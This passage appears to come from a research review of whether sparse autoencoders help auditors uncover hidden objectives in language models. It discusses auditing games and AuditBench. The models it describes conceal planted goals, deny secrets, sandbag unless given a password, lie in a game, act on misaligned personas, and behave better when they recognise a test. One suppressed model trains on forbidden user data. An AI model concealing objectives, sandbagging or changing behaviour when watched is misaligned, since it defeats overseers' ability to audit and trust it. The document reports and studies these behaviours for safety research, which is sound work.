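These rates also mean that an unsuccessful audit would be weak evidence that a model is safe. In the earlier example, 10% of the models have a hidden behavior. If the investigator agent did equally well on those models, finding nothing would lower the probability that a model has one from 10% to about 9% after one run and about 6% after the pooled runs. These figures apply to the agent with all its tools, so the SAE's own contribution could be smaller.

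The measured rates may overstate how well the agents would do in other audits, because Bricken and colleagues used this game both to develop the agents and to test them. They took steps to avoid tailoring the agents to the game, but they warn that the results may still be unrepresentative. A developer who keeps adjusting an agent's instructions and tools until it does better on one model may be fitting them to that model's peculiarities. The rates could also be too low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the grader Bricken and colleagues used gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals, instead of training data, to show that the model knew about its biases. Some successful uses of interpretability may therefore have counted as failures.

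The agents are also imperfect substitutes for human auditors. They sometimes lost track of what they had done during a long investigation, which is less likely to happen to a human team. Bricken and colleagues therefore draw only limited conclusions about which tools would help people.

The researchers judged that two of the agents' tools, interpretability and semantic search of the training data, were key to winning. This judgment alone doesn't show that the agents learned anything from the model's activations that they couldn't have learned from its data, because an SAE trained on the planted documents could lead an agent to the same text as semantic search.

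A different comparison by Bricken and colleagues separates the two possibilities better. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the audited model, but failed with one trained on data that lacked the synthetic documents. SAEs trained without those documents did not learn clear latents for the concept of a reward model. The agents therefore failed at least partly because the SAE's coverage was incomplete, although the grading error may have made the failure look more complete than it was.

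This comparison is stronger evidence of what the SAE contributed than anything in the human game, because the two conditions differed mainly in whether the SAE had been trained on the documents. But it covers only one objective in one model. An SAE without special training data might do better on a hidden behavior that depends on a concept common in ordinary text, such as flattery.

### Premises the game supports and leaves untested

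Even with a suitable latent in the dictionary, the auditors still had to find it. Both SAE teams found relevant latents quickly, which gives the ranking premise some support. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic study by Lindsey and colleagues, helps explain why. They examined a model with the same planted objective, using a relative of SAEs that also breaks the model's computation into readable features. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that features related to the biases were active on all of the assistant's responses, whatever the subject. An auditor therefore had a good chance of activating the right features with almost any prompt.

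Their position in the text also helped. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues often saw these features on the token that introduces the assistant's response, so an auditor who checked that token had far fewer activations to go through. A behavior that appears only in certain situations, like the supplier bias imagined earlier, would be harder to find this way. The layer mattered too, because Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for reward model bias just before the middle of the model but none in later layers. An auditor with an SAE on a late layer might therefore have found no such feature.

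Inference is the premise that the human game supports best, because both SAE teams got from latents to the right objective. But the step from latent to hypothesis was unusually short. The passages that most activated one latent described the biases of reward models, which is close to the objective itself. With the latent for connecting words in Kempf and colleagues' comparison, the reader has to infer most of the hypothesis. The low success rate of single agent runs shows that finding the latent and then taking even this short step was not easy for an AI auditor.

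The game does not establish that SAEs give auditors an advantage, because the third team won without one. The fourth team's failure isn't evidence of an advantage either, because that team lacked the training data and unrestricted sampling as well as an SAE.

After the game, Marks and colleagues also compared eight auditing techniques, using auditors who knew the objective. SAE analysis and analysis of the training data were the most effective. Searching the data for keywords worked only if the auditor already knew which words to look for. This limitation seems to favor the SAE, but semantic search largely removes it, because a rough description of the suspected problem can retrieve documents that use different words. Marks later wrote that semantic search was a good baseline in the game. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he and his colleagues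 had realized, and that interpretability overall is somewhat less necessary than they had thought.

Even without the training data, some unusual ways of sampling from the model revealed information about its objective. The replication by Sheshadri and colleagues reports the original study's rates for two of them. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's response, and 1.2% of samples revealed something about reward model biases. In third person sampling, the model continues a text about an assistant with strange habits, and 11.4% of samples revealed something about the biases, so an auditor would need about nine samples on average to get a revealing one.

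The higher figure makes the technique look somewhat easier than it is. In the example that Sheshadri and colleagues print, the text already mentions inappropriate chocolate in recipes, so an auditor would first have to notice that quirk in conversation. Both techniques also failed almost completely in the group's open replication, which used a different form of training against confession. Still, in the original game they took far fewer resources than training an SAE, and they needed neither the training data nor the model's activations.

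Access to the model's internals did not guarantee success. Marks and colleagues tried to disrupt the model's ability to keep a secret by fuzzing, which adds random noise to its activations while it responds. At the best noise level they tested, the model revealed its goal in about 0.7% of responses, roughly five times the normal rate but still rare. The SAE clearly did better in this game. But in the later AuditBench experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues found that an SAE gave an agent little benefit on any type of model.

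The resemblance premise remains untested, because one planted objective can't show how auditors would do on objectives that arise by accident. Marks suggests that training against confession may have given this model something like a reflex to avoid certain topics, whereas a more realistic model with a secret might decide what to conceal by reasoning about its situation. He says fuzzing might therefore work better on other models, since noise could disrupt careful reasoning more than a reflex. This difference also limits what the SAE victories can show, because a model that reasons about when to conceal its objective might represent it only on some prompts, and auditors would then lose the advantage of features that are active on every response.

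## Audits with dictionaries not trained on the planted behavior

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) in the original auditing game was trained on the documents that planted the objective. An outside auditor usually has only a general-purpose dictionary that someone else trained on ordinary text. Such a dictionary gives a fairer test of coverage and ranking, because its training data wasn't chosen with the behavior in mind. Researchers have tested such dictionaries on a copy of the original objective, three kinds of planted secret, and models that deliberately underperform.

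### Latent 30277

In December 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues published their open replication of the game's model, based on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They trained it on the same synthetic documents about invented reward model biases. They then sampled six responses to each of many ordinary chat prompts, had a classifier count the biases each response exploited, and trained the model to prefer the two responses with the highest counts over the two with the lowest. Finally, they trained it not to reveal its objective. Afterwards it almost never did, even when an automated questioner was given the objective or wrote the beginning of the model's response.

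For the audit, they used a public SAE from Goodfire, a company that makes interpretability tools. Goodfire trained it on real chatbot conversations and released it in January 2025, two months before Anthropic described the planted objective. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* presents it as a general aid for finding patterns a model has learned.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the finished model on every prompt from the preference training. They recorded each latent's activation on the token that introduces the assistant's response and summed these activations over all the prompts. They then examined the 20 latents with the largest totals, about 0.03% of the dictionary's 65,536 latents.

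Latent 30277, one of the 20, was active where the model exploited a bias in its responses, for example by putting a country's population in parentheses, writing numbers with needless decimals, recommending a movie or encouraging the user to vote. It was also active where the planted documents mention the fictional Oxford study or describe one of the biases. Sheshadri and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned a common mechanism behind these behaviors and had connected it to the planted documents.

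This seems to support both premises. A dictionary not trained on the planted documents had a latent that followed the behavior, and a search that didn't use the list of biases ranked that latent in the top 20. But in the original model, auditing agents had failed with an SAE that was also not trained on the documents, so the result needs explaining.

In the original Llama, latent 30277 is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms and discussions of technology. It is also active on text about machine learning, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may be why it became associated with the biases. The dictionary therefore seems to have had no latent for the idea of a biased reward model, and the extra training apparently gave an existing direction a new use.

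The researchers also knew what they were looking for. The invented biases cover numbers, recipes, movies, voting and much else, so someone who knows the list can recognize a pattern that others would miss, but may also see chance matches. Sheshadri and colleagues give examples of the latent's behavior but do not report how often it is active when the model exploits no bias, or inactive when the model exploits one. They did not run an auditing game, and they write that they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team find the objective.

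### Responsive and informative latents

Latent 30277 shows that coverage can mean two things. A latent is responsive if it becomes more active when the model shows the hidden behavior. It is informative if someone who doesn't know the behavior could reach the right hypothesis from its label or the passages that activate it. An auditor needs an informative latent. Researchers who already know the behavior can easily show that a latent is responsive, but they will find it hard to judge whether someone else could have identified the behavior from it.

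An auditor who did not already know the planted behavior would probably skip latent 30277 if they read only a label based on ordinary text. The label would mention chemistry or technology, and the auditor would move on to the next of the 20 latents. They would learn more from the passages in the audited model's own responses that activate the latent. Population figures, needless decimals and movie recommendations would appear there side by side, which suggests that several odd habits have one cause. To identify that cause, the auditor would still need another source, such as the planted documents. An auditor with access to those documents could also find them by semantic search.

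Nobody has tested this with a blind auditor, but it is a reason not to rely on the labels published with a public SAE. Those labels describe the original model, and further training can change what a latent responds to.

An independent follow-up, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, used the same model and SAE and found latents that respond to concealment but reveal little about what is concealed. It compares 3,573 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair concealing the objective and the other confessing to it. By the author's count, 43 latents were more active on the concealing responses after a strict correction for testing many latents at once. The count may be slightly too high, because one of the five latents printed as examples misses the stated threshold. Of the two latents the author examined, one is active on stock phrases such as "As an AI language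 model" and the other on compliments such as "That's an excellent question". Neither has an apparent connection to reward models.

An auditor could not have run this search, because it requires confessions, which the finished model almost never gives. Some of the difference comes from the wording of the responses rather than from the training. When the author ran the same texts through the original Llama, the latent for compliments still showed about half the difference.

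### Three planted secrets

A better test gives the latents to an auditor who doesn't know the answer, and Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, did this for three kinds of secret. They trained each model to use its secret and to deny knowing it:

- In the Taboo setting, Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word does not appear in the training data.
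- In the User Gender setting, Gemma 2 9B answers every question as if the user were a woman, or in another version a man.
- In the Secret Side Constraint setting, Llama 3.3 70B follows an instruction written in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. One such instruction was "demonstrate firm resolve".

For each training example about a Taboo word or the user's gender, the researchers added about ten unrelated chat examples. They had left these out in an earlier draft, and the Taboo models' activations were so biased toward the secret that activation-based methods looked unrealistically good.

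All the SAEs were public ones trained on the original models. To choose which latents to show the auditor, Cywiński and colleagues scored each latent *f* by

$$
s_f = m_f \times \log\frac{1}{d_f}
$$

Here *m<sub>f</sub>* is the latent's average activation over a set of selected tokens, and *d<sub>f</sub>* is the share of tokens in general text on which the latent is active. The first factor is much like the total that Sheshadri and colleagues used. The second raises the rank of latents that are rarely active. It is about 0.69 for a latent active on half of all tokens and about 6.9 for one active on a thousandth, so the rarer latent gets the same score with a tenth of the average activation. This weighting keeps latents that are active on almost every token out of the top ranks, but it also favors latents for any unusual topic in the prompt.

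The researchers chose the tokens with the secret in mind. They used first-person pronouns in the user's question for User Gender, and the code itself for the encoded instruction. An auditor with no idea what kind of secret to look for would not know to choose these tokens.

The auditor was a small language model. It received one prompt, the audited model's response, the kind of secret that model had, and the highest-scoring latents (50 for Taboo, 200 for User Gender and 5 for each token of the encoded instruction). One version described each latent by its label, and another by the words whose representations in the audited model are closest to the latent's direction.

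Cywiński and colleagues compared the SAEs with two simpler white-box methods, which also use the model's activations. The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one and lists the words the model would predict next. Embedding similarity lists the words whose representations are closest to the activation vector. The black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs, included prefilling and user persona sampling, both of which were used in the original game. Some prompts asked for the secret directly, and others were ordinary questions whose answers could reveal it.

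The table shows how often the auditor guessed the secret, in percent. For the encoded instruction, it shows how similar the best of five guesses was to the true instruction, as rated by another language model.

| Information given to the auditor | Taboo, ordinary | Taboo, direct | Gender, ordinary | Gender, direct | Instruction, ordinary | Instruction, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 42.1 | 1.1 | 51.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 13.4 |
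| SAE labels | 62.4 | 1.4 | 85.4 | 87.0 | 19.9 | 26.3 |
| SAE closest words | 84.7 | 2.9 | 57.6 | 60.7 | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| Logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 18.5 | 21.4 |
| Embedding similarity | 85.1 | 2.8 | 55.7 | 57.9 | 48.8 | 52.2 |
| Prefilling | – | 4.3 | – | 95.5 | – | 95.9 |
| User persona sampling | – | 7.2 | – | 97.7 | – | 96.8 |

SAE labels were clearly the best white-box method for User Gender. This is good evidence that a general-purpose dictionary can expose something a model denies, but the task was much narrower than an audit. The auditor chose between only two answers, and it had first filtered the 200 labels to keep those related to gender. An auditor who didn't know that gender mattered would have had to notice it among labels about pronouns, health and the topic of the question.

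In the other two settings, the labels left out much of the information in the latents. On ordinary Taboo prompts, the auditor succeeded 62% of the time with the labels and 85% with the closest words for the same latents. Only the descriptions of the latents differed, so the gap reflects how informative the descriptions were rather than how the latents responded. The logit lens, which doesn't use an SAE, did as well as the closest words.

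The printed examples for "gold" show how misleading labels hindered the audit. Five of the 50 labels mention gold, so an auditor had a fair chance of identifying the word. But one latent whose closest words are all forms of "yellow" has a label about yellow fever and associated viruses. Another, whose closest words include "declined", "refused" and "refusal", has a label about production and network agreements. An auditor searching the labels for signs of concealment would have missed that latent.

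Cywiński and colleagues state that words worked better than labels in all three settings, but in their own figures, labels worked better for User Gender. It seems more likely that labels work for broad attributes, such as gender, and words work for specific ones. Of the three settings, the encoded instruction is the closest to a real audit, because a hidden objective usually takes a phrase or a sentence to describe. On ordinary prompts in that setting, the auditor did slightly worse with the labels than with no extra information. The researchers say the SAE was limited there because its dictionary sometimes had no latent for a concept in the instruction, and when it did, the label was often too broad to reveal the words.

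Irrelevant labels can also make an auditor less accurate. As a control, the researchers gave the Taboo auditor labels from the original Gemma, which had no secret word. Its success rate on ordinary prompts fell from 42% to 19%. The drop would probably be smaller for a stronger auditor that could test its guesses.

### How the prompt affects ranking

The Taboo results also show how much the ranking depends on the prompt. With the same models and SAE, the auditor's success with labels fell from 62% on ordinary prompts to 1.4% on direct ones. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model has to represent its secret word internally to give a hint, but can refuse a direct question without doing so. The SAE has a latent for "gold" in both cases, but it may be inactive on the direct prompts. An earlier study of Taboo models, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*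 (2025), reports a case more favorable to the auditor. While a model with the secret word "smile" was responding, a latent for that word was strongly active on several tokens, although the response never used it.

The activations during the refusals may have held more information about the secret word than this explanation implies. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activation vectors given as input. On the direct Taboo prompts, their oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the logit lens, the best earlier white-box method. For the encoded instruction, it scored 59%, against 52% for the best earlier white-box method. The activations on direct prompts therefore contained some information about the secret word that the public SAE and its ranking had failed to reveal.

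On direct prompts, prefilling and user persona sampling beat every white-box method in the table, though not the oracle on Taboo words. Both are less dependable than the table suggests. For User Gender, the researchers tried ten beginnings for the model's response on separate validation prompts. One succeeded 88% of the time, while the other nine ranged from 45% to 71%. An auditor without known answers to check against could not have told which one to trust. The white-box methods had a similar advantage, because the researchers also chose the layers for the Gemma models by testing.

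### Suspicious labels in an ordinary model

A label can also suggest a hidden behavior that isn't there. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models trained to underperform on capability tests unless the prompt contained a password. A team tried to distinguish these models from harmless ones without being told which were which, and mostly failed. The team did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, the researchers applied Goodfire's public SAE to the two underperforming models, both based on Llama 3.3 70B, already knowing that these models had been trained to underperform.

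Some of the most active latents had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal. Such labels were more common than in the original Llama, whose top latents more often concerned step-by-step mathematics and logic. Unlike a label about chemistry, these labels could plausibly have led someone who didn't know about the planted behavior to suspect it.

However, there were similar grounds for suspecting the original Llama. Its most active latent on the tests was labeled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model had not openly refused anything. This latent was not among the top 20 on ordinary chat prompts, so comparing the tests with ordinary use would have made the original Llama look even more suspicious.

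Another latent, labeled as the assistant acknowledging potentially incorrect information, was more active in one of the underperforming models during tests. But it was not among the most active latents, and its activation was only weakly related to how much the model underperformed. It stood out mainly in comparisons with the original Llama and with the same model after it had received the password. The blind team had access to neither. Taylor and colleagues remain "largely divided" on how much SAEs would have helped the team.

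## Findings reported outside auditing games

In an auditing game, someone has planted the behavior and knows the answer. Researchers have also used latents to investigate a strange side effect of fine-tuning, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and an accidental pattern in a dataset. Nobody planted these as puzzles, so they bear on the resemblance premise. How much they support it depends on what the researchers already knew, how many latents they examined, and how they confirmed their findings.

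### A side effect of training on bad advice

Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects has the same effect. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

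So the researchers knew about the misbehavior before they looked at any latents. What they did not know was why such narrow training had such a broad effect. To find out, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using part of the model's original training text. They then took 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehavior, ran them through the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked each latent *f* by

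$$
\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{a}_f^{\,\text{before}}
$$

where *ā<sub>f</sub>* is the latent's average activation on those prompts. They averaged this increase over nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000 latents, about 0.05% of the dictionary.

Reading 1,000 latents would have been slow, so the researchers tested them automatically by steering. This means adding a multiple of the latent's decoder direction **d**<sub>f</sub> to the activation vector at every token:

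$$
\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_f
$$

They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents at the same strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. For each of these, they looked for the highest strength that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent. This narrowed the set to ten latents, which they interpreted mainly by reading the texts that activate them most.

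The latent with the strongest effect had ranked tenth by Δ<sub>f</sub>. It is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona." The next three latents respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Steering toward the toxic persona made the original model answer like a comically evil character, and steering away from it suppressed the misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they would give such advice.

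The misaligned model behaved better when the researchers subtracted the direction, which is good evidence that the direction helps explain the misbehavior. Steering with 1,000 latents will turn up some that make a model behave badly, perhaps only because they disrupt it. But subtracting a merely disruptive direction would be unlikely to improve a misaligned model's behavior.

An auditor could not have followed the same procedure, because it uses knowledge of the misbehavior twice, first to choose the prompts for the ranking and then to grade the steered answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. To test whether the ranking would work without that knowledge, they replaced the 44 prompts with 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset and ranked the latents again. The table lists the ten latents in order of their steering effect.

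| Latent | Rank on prompts that reveal the misbehavior | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcastic bad advice | 89 | 73 |
| Reported sarcasm | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic characters in stories | 55 | 47 |
| Opposite of common sense | 340 | 795 |
| Fan fiction with conflict | 274 | below 1,000 |
| Mixed fiction and narration | 401 | 573 |
| Playing down events | 249 | 322 |
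| Harsh reviews | 269 | 316 |
| First-person writing | 573 | below 1,000 |

The four latents with the strongest effects stayed in the top 100, so a patient auditor could have reached them without knowing about the misbehavior. The auditor would have read 44 other latents before the first one for sarcasm and 57 before the one for the toxic persona. None of the four would have been in the top 20, the number Sheshadri and colleagues examined in their replication of the auditing game.

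The second ranking still had an advantage that most auditors would lack, because it averages over nine datasets on different subjects. This favors latents the datasets share over latents for one subject, such as car repair or tax law. Wang and colleagues report that a single misaligned model is enough to surface the most relevant latents, but they say this about the ranking that used the revealing prompts. They also don't know how to do the steering step without a way to grade the misbehavior. An auditor who couldn't grade it would have to notice the toxic persona latent in the list and guess that it mattered.

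Two further results come closer to detecting a problem that ordinary tests miss. The toxic persona latent was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored 0% on the misalignment test, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests. In both cases, however, the researchers had already linked the latent to misbehavior, so they were using it to detect a known concept. Simple probes have usually been better at this.

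Wang and colleagues call their study a relatively straightforward auditing scenario because a grader could easily recognize the misbehavior, and the fine-tuning was so brief and narrow that misaligned representations were likely to be among the most prominent changes. They also write that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler methods, but they base this on experience rather than a measured comparison. Some of the same explanation also appeared in plain text. When they used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers in a different model that writes out its reasoning, the reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona."

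### Signs that a model recognizes a test

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes the model and the tests the company ran on it before release, includes what Anthropic believes was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. The audit focused on whether the model recognizes tests. During training, the model had increasingly remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and models that make such remarks rarely misbehave. Anthropic worried that the model might also recognize tests without saying so, and that its good behavior might partly depend on that recognition.

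The general hypothesis therefore came from the model's own words, and the hidden part was its unstated recognition. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot taken partway through the model's later training, then ranked latents by how much their average activation increased between an early version of the model and the final one. The card lists the top ten latents for each of six datasets, four of which test for misbehavior such as blackmail or sabotaging research.

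The auditors took note of four latents, labeled "fake or suspicious content," "fictional content and entities," "machine-generated text" and "Rationalism and AI safety." These latents account for 10 of the 40 entries in the lists for the four misbehavior tests. One of the tests uses invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong. Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts for that test, so the increase there can't simply reflect the model's remarks about being tested, which appear in its responses.

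This step required a lot of judgment, because many of the other entries on the lists concern punctuation in data files, fragments of words or programming code. The latent that increased most on the financial crime test was labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay," and it also made the lists for blackmail and research sabotage. It may respond to role-play in general, which would fit the idea that the model represents the scenarios as fiction, but Anthropic did not include it in its later experiments. Someone without a hypothesis might have pursued it first. Anthropic had also replaced the automatic labels of all four interesting latents with manual ones, so the published lists are easier to interpret than the original ones.

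To confirm that these latents mattered, Anthropic suppressed them by steering in the opposite direction. It did the same with six other latents found by less systematic methods, such as checking which ones were active when the model mentioned a test. Four more directions came from pairs of sentences instead of the SAE. One was the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and those for "The following is a real scenario."

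On 100 of the invented scenarios, the unmodified model mentioned being tested more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. For most directions, suppression caused misbehavior in either none of the scenarios or 1 to 5% of them, and the highest rate was 8 to 9%. As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random latents at the same strength, which reduced the remarks by less and caused no misbehavior. It is therefore unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. Even at its highest rate, the model misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of the scenarios.

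The effect was smaller in other tests. On 50 research sabotage scenarios, suppression led to misbehavior in at most a few cases, and on the financial crime test it led to none. In longer conversations run by an auditing agent, suppressing the latent for fake or suspicious content increased several kinds of concerning behavior. In one conversation, the model had access to user data marked "Do Not Use." It normally excluded the data, but with the latent suppressed it trained another model on it while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Most of the increase came from the model going along with harmful situations like this one, and Anthropic did not see it pursue harmful goals of its own.

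These experiments show that the directions can influence behavior, but not how much they do so without intervention. To estimate this, Anthropic examined 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model, which misbehaved more often. Among responses that did not mention a test, the four original latents predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance. The audit found a plausible lead and some evidence that unspoken recognition of a test affects behavior, but what it found explained only a small part of the variation between responses.

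Anthropic also found signs of unspoken recognition without using an SAE. For each possible next token, a language model computes a score called a logit. Anthropic exaggerated the differences between the new model and an older one by sampling from

$$
\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\left(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}\right)
$$

The amplified model is identical to the ordinary new model when α is zero. With α at one, it sometimes pointed out that a scenario was a test when the ordinary model had not. This method requires two versions of the model and access to their logits, which a developer already has. Its results are in plain language, so auditors don't have to interpret labels. The SAE provided specific directions to suppress, but so did the pairs of sentences once the auditors knew what to look for.

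Anthropic has continued to use latents in later audits. It lists SAE features among its practical tools for investigating Claude Opus 4.6, along with activation oracles and attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an output. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a different way of selecting latents, using gradient attributions to estimate how strongly each one affects an output. The latents have labels such as "strategic manipulation," "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing." Ranking latents this way can filter out those that are very active but have little effect on the response. But an auditor must first choose an output to analyze, so the method is better suited to explaining a suspicious response than to finding one.

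Suppressing test awareness may have larger effects in newer models. All Things How, a technology site, describes another Anthropic model's assessment, a draft of which Mythos Preview had reviewed. Suppressing the model's representations of being tested increased deceptive behavior more than in earlier models, and Anthropic had not fully resolved the finding when it released the model. The finding affects how much developers can trust their tests, but it is weaker evidence about SAEs because the Sonnet 4.5 audit shows that researchers can also find such representations with pairs of sentences.

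### An accidental pattern in a dataset

OpenAI and Anthropic both started with a behavior they had already seen. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had no such starting point when they noticed the latent for question marks that exposed an accidental difference between their harmful and harmless prompts. They do not report how many other latents they read first. They could easily confirm the problem by looking at the data. They also found and removed other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

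This is the only one of the three cases in which the latents both surfaced and identified a problem that nobody had suspected. But the problem was in the data, not the model. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers could use an SAE for a small open model to check data intended for a larger one, because the check depends only on the text.

Smith and colleagues mention a related finding by Kantamneni and colleagues. In a dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, so many of the official labels were wrong that a single SAE latent classified the sentences about as accurately as the labels did. Kantamneni and colleagues also exposed such problems with simpler methods, so Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found the problems in their own data without an SAE, given more time. The SAE's advantage may therefore have been speed, which neither team measured.

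### Lies that most deception latents missed

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) examined latents while models told obvious lies. The study adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to secret factions. The prompt gives the model a made-up record of earlier rounds and the role of Fascist Leader, who wins if the others elect him. The other players demand to know which side the model is on. Lying is against the rules, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models lied at least once, though some lied much less often than others. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30.

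The researchers then checked whether latents with deception-related labels in Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2 were active when the model lied. Those labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Of the latents they expected to see, only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by steering with more than 100 latents with deception-related labels from Goodfire's SAE. None of them worked, even at the lowest setting. Suppressing a latent for bananas with the same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

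One possible reason is that a latent labeled "deception" responds to text about deception, such as a story of betrayal, but a player who falsely claims to be a Liberal writes about voting records and trust. DeLeeuw and colleagues consider that the labels may be wrong or that the SAE may not have captured whatever produces the lies. Their experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and they call the results preliminary.

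The study is weaker evidence about finding hidden behaviors than its results might suggest. The researchers prompted the models to play "ruthlessly" and care only about winning, so the lies were not evidence of a hidden objective. The researchers also looked up a concept they had already named, a kind of task at which even defenders of SAEs expect them to do badly. Nobody ranked all the latents on these responses, but an auditor who did might have noticed the one for secrecy and become suspicious.

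The results do undermine another use of latents, treating the absence of deception latents as a sign that a model is honest. When Anthropic compared training stages of Sonnet 4.5, it found no latents related to deception or secrecy among the large changes. Anthropic cites this as part of its evidence that the model does not engage in sophisticated strategic deception, but concedes that the finding is not conclusive. The experiments by DeLeeuw and colleagues used a different model and method, but they justify that caution by showing that a model can tell a plain lie while most of the latents labeled "deception" are inactive.

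DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a model 149 prompts about insider trading and ranked latents by the difference in average activation between cases where the model made the trade and cases where it refused. The top latents separated the two groups fairly clearly, and the researchers suggest that these latents reflect ethical decision-making. This is doubtful because their labels include "trade execution code patterns" and "quantity fields in structured data," so the latents may only be distinguishing text that contains a trading order from text that does not. The researchers also had to know which responses were trades and which were refusals before they could rank the latents.

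### Which searches get reported

It is hard to estimate from these cases how often searching latents works, because the teams chose what to study and what to publish. A researcher who reads 200 latents and learns nothing usually has no result to report. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that one successful application of SAEs does not show the method will work in "less cherry-picked cases."

Part of the problem arises within a single study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of latents have labels that would look suspicious to an auditor even though they have nothing to do with a hidden behavior. If an auditor reads 40 latents, the chance that at least one of them looks suspicious is

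$$
1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87
$$

if the latents are independent. A suspicious label is therefore much less impressive if it came from a list of 40 than if it was the only one the auditor read. Readers need to know the length of the list to tell the difference.

Knowing the answer in advance adds to this effect. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) builds on the work of Wang and colleagues and ranks latents by how much their activation changes. For each subject area, it takes the 200 latents with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases. The researchers then select from these by hand, favoring latents whose descriptions mention topics such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. This makes sense for studying a known misbehavior, but it ensures that the selected latents look relevant. An auditor working from the full list would see a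 much less obvious pattern.

Steering tests reduce the risk that a published latent is a false lead. Wang and colleagues are unusually open about their search, reporting how many latents they ranked, steered and kept. Anthropic's control with random latents serves a similar purpose. But testing a successful find doesn't show how many other searches found nothing.

Suppose researchers search for hidden behaviors in 100 models that have them and succeed in 10. If they publish every success but only one in ten failures, readers will see 10 successes and 9 failures. The published success rate will be 53%, although the true rate is 10%, even if all ten published finds are correct.

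Selection can also affect negative results, because a striking failure is easier to publish than an unclear result. DeLeeuw and colleagues steered more than 100 deception latents, but they used one dictionary and one kind of lie, so their results can't show how often such latents fail in general. The toxic persona finding likewise can't show how often a search succeeds.

System cards could help with this problem, because developers publish them when they release a model, whether or not an audit of its internals found anything. The Sonnet 4.5 card helps somewhat by printing full lists of latents, including dull and puzzling ones. But it doesn't report how many latents the auditors considered when choosing the six extra ones to suppress. If a developer ran the same search on every model and published the full lists each time, readers could at least count how often the search led to a finding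 that later tests confirmed.

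## How much sparse autoencoders add to other auditing tools

Researchers have to run many audits with the same auditor, changing only the tools, to measure how often a search of latents succeeds and whether another tool would have exposed the same behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues did this in *AuditBench*, released in February 2026. Their results mainly test two premises of the argument for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), that an auditor can infer the right hypothesis from a latent and that SAEs have an advantage over other tools.

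### The models and the auditor

AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, all playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and another favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

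The researchers planted each behavior in two ways. For transcript distillation, they used 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones. For synthetic document fine-tuning, they used 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, at this stage, the models trained on transcripts confessed on about 9% of test prompts and those trained on documents on about 51%.

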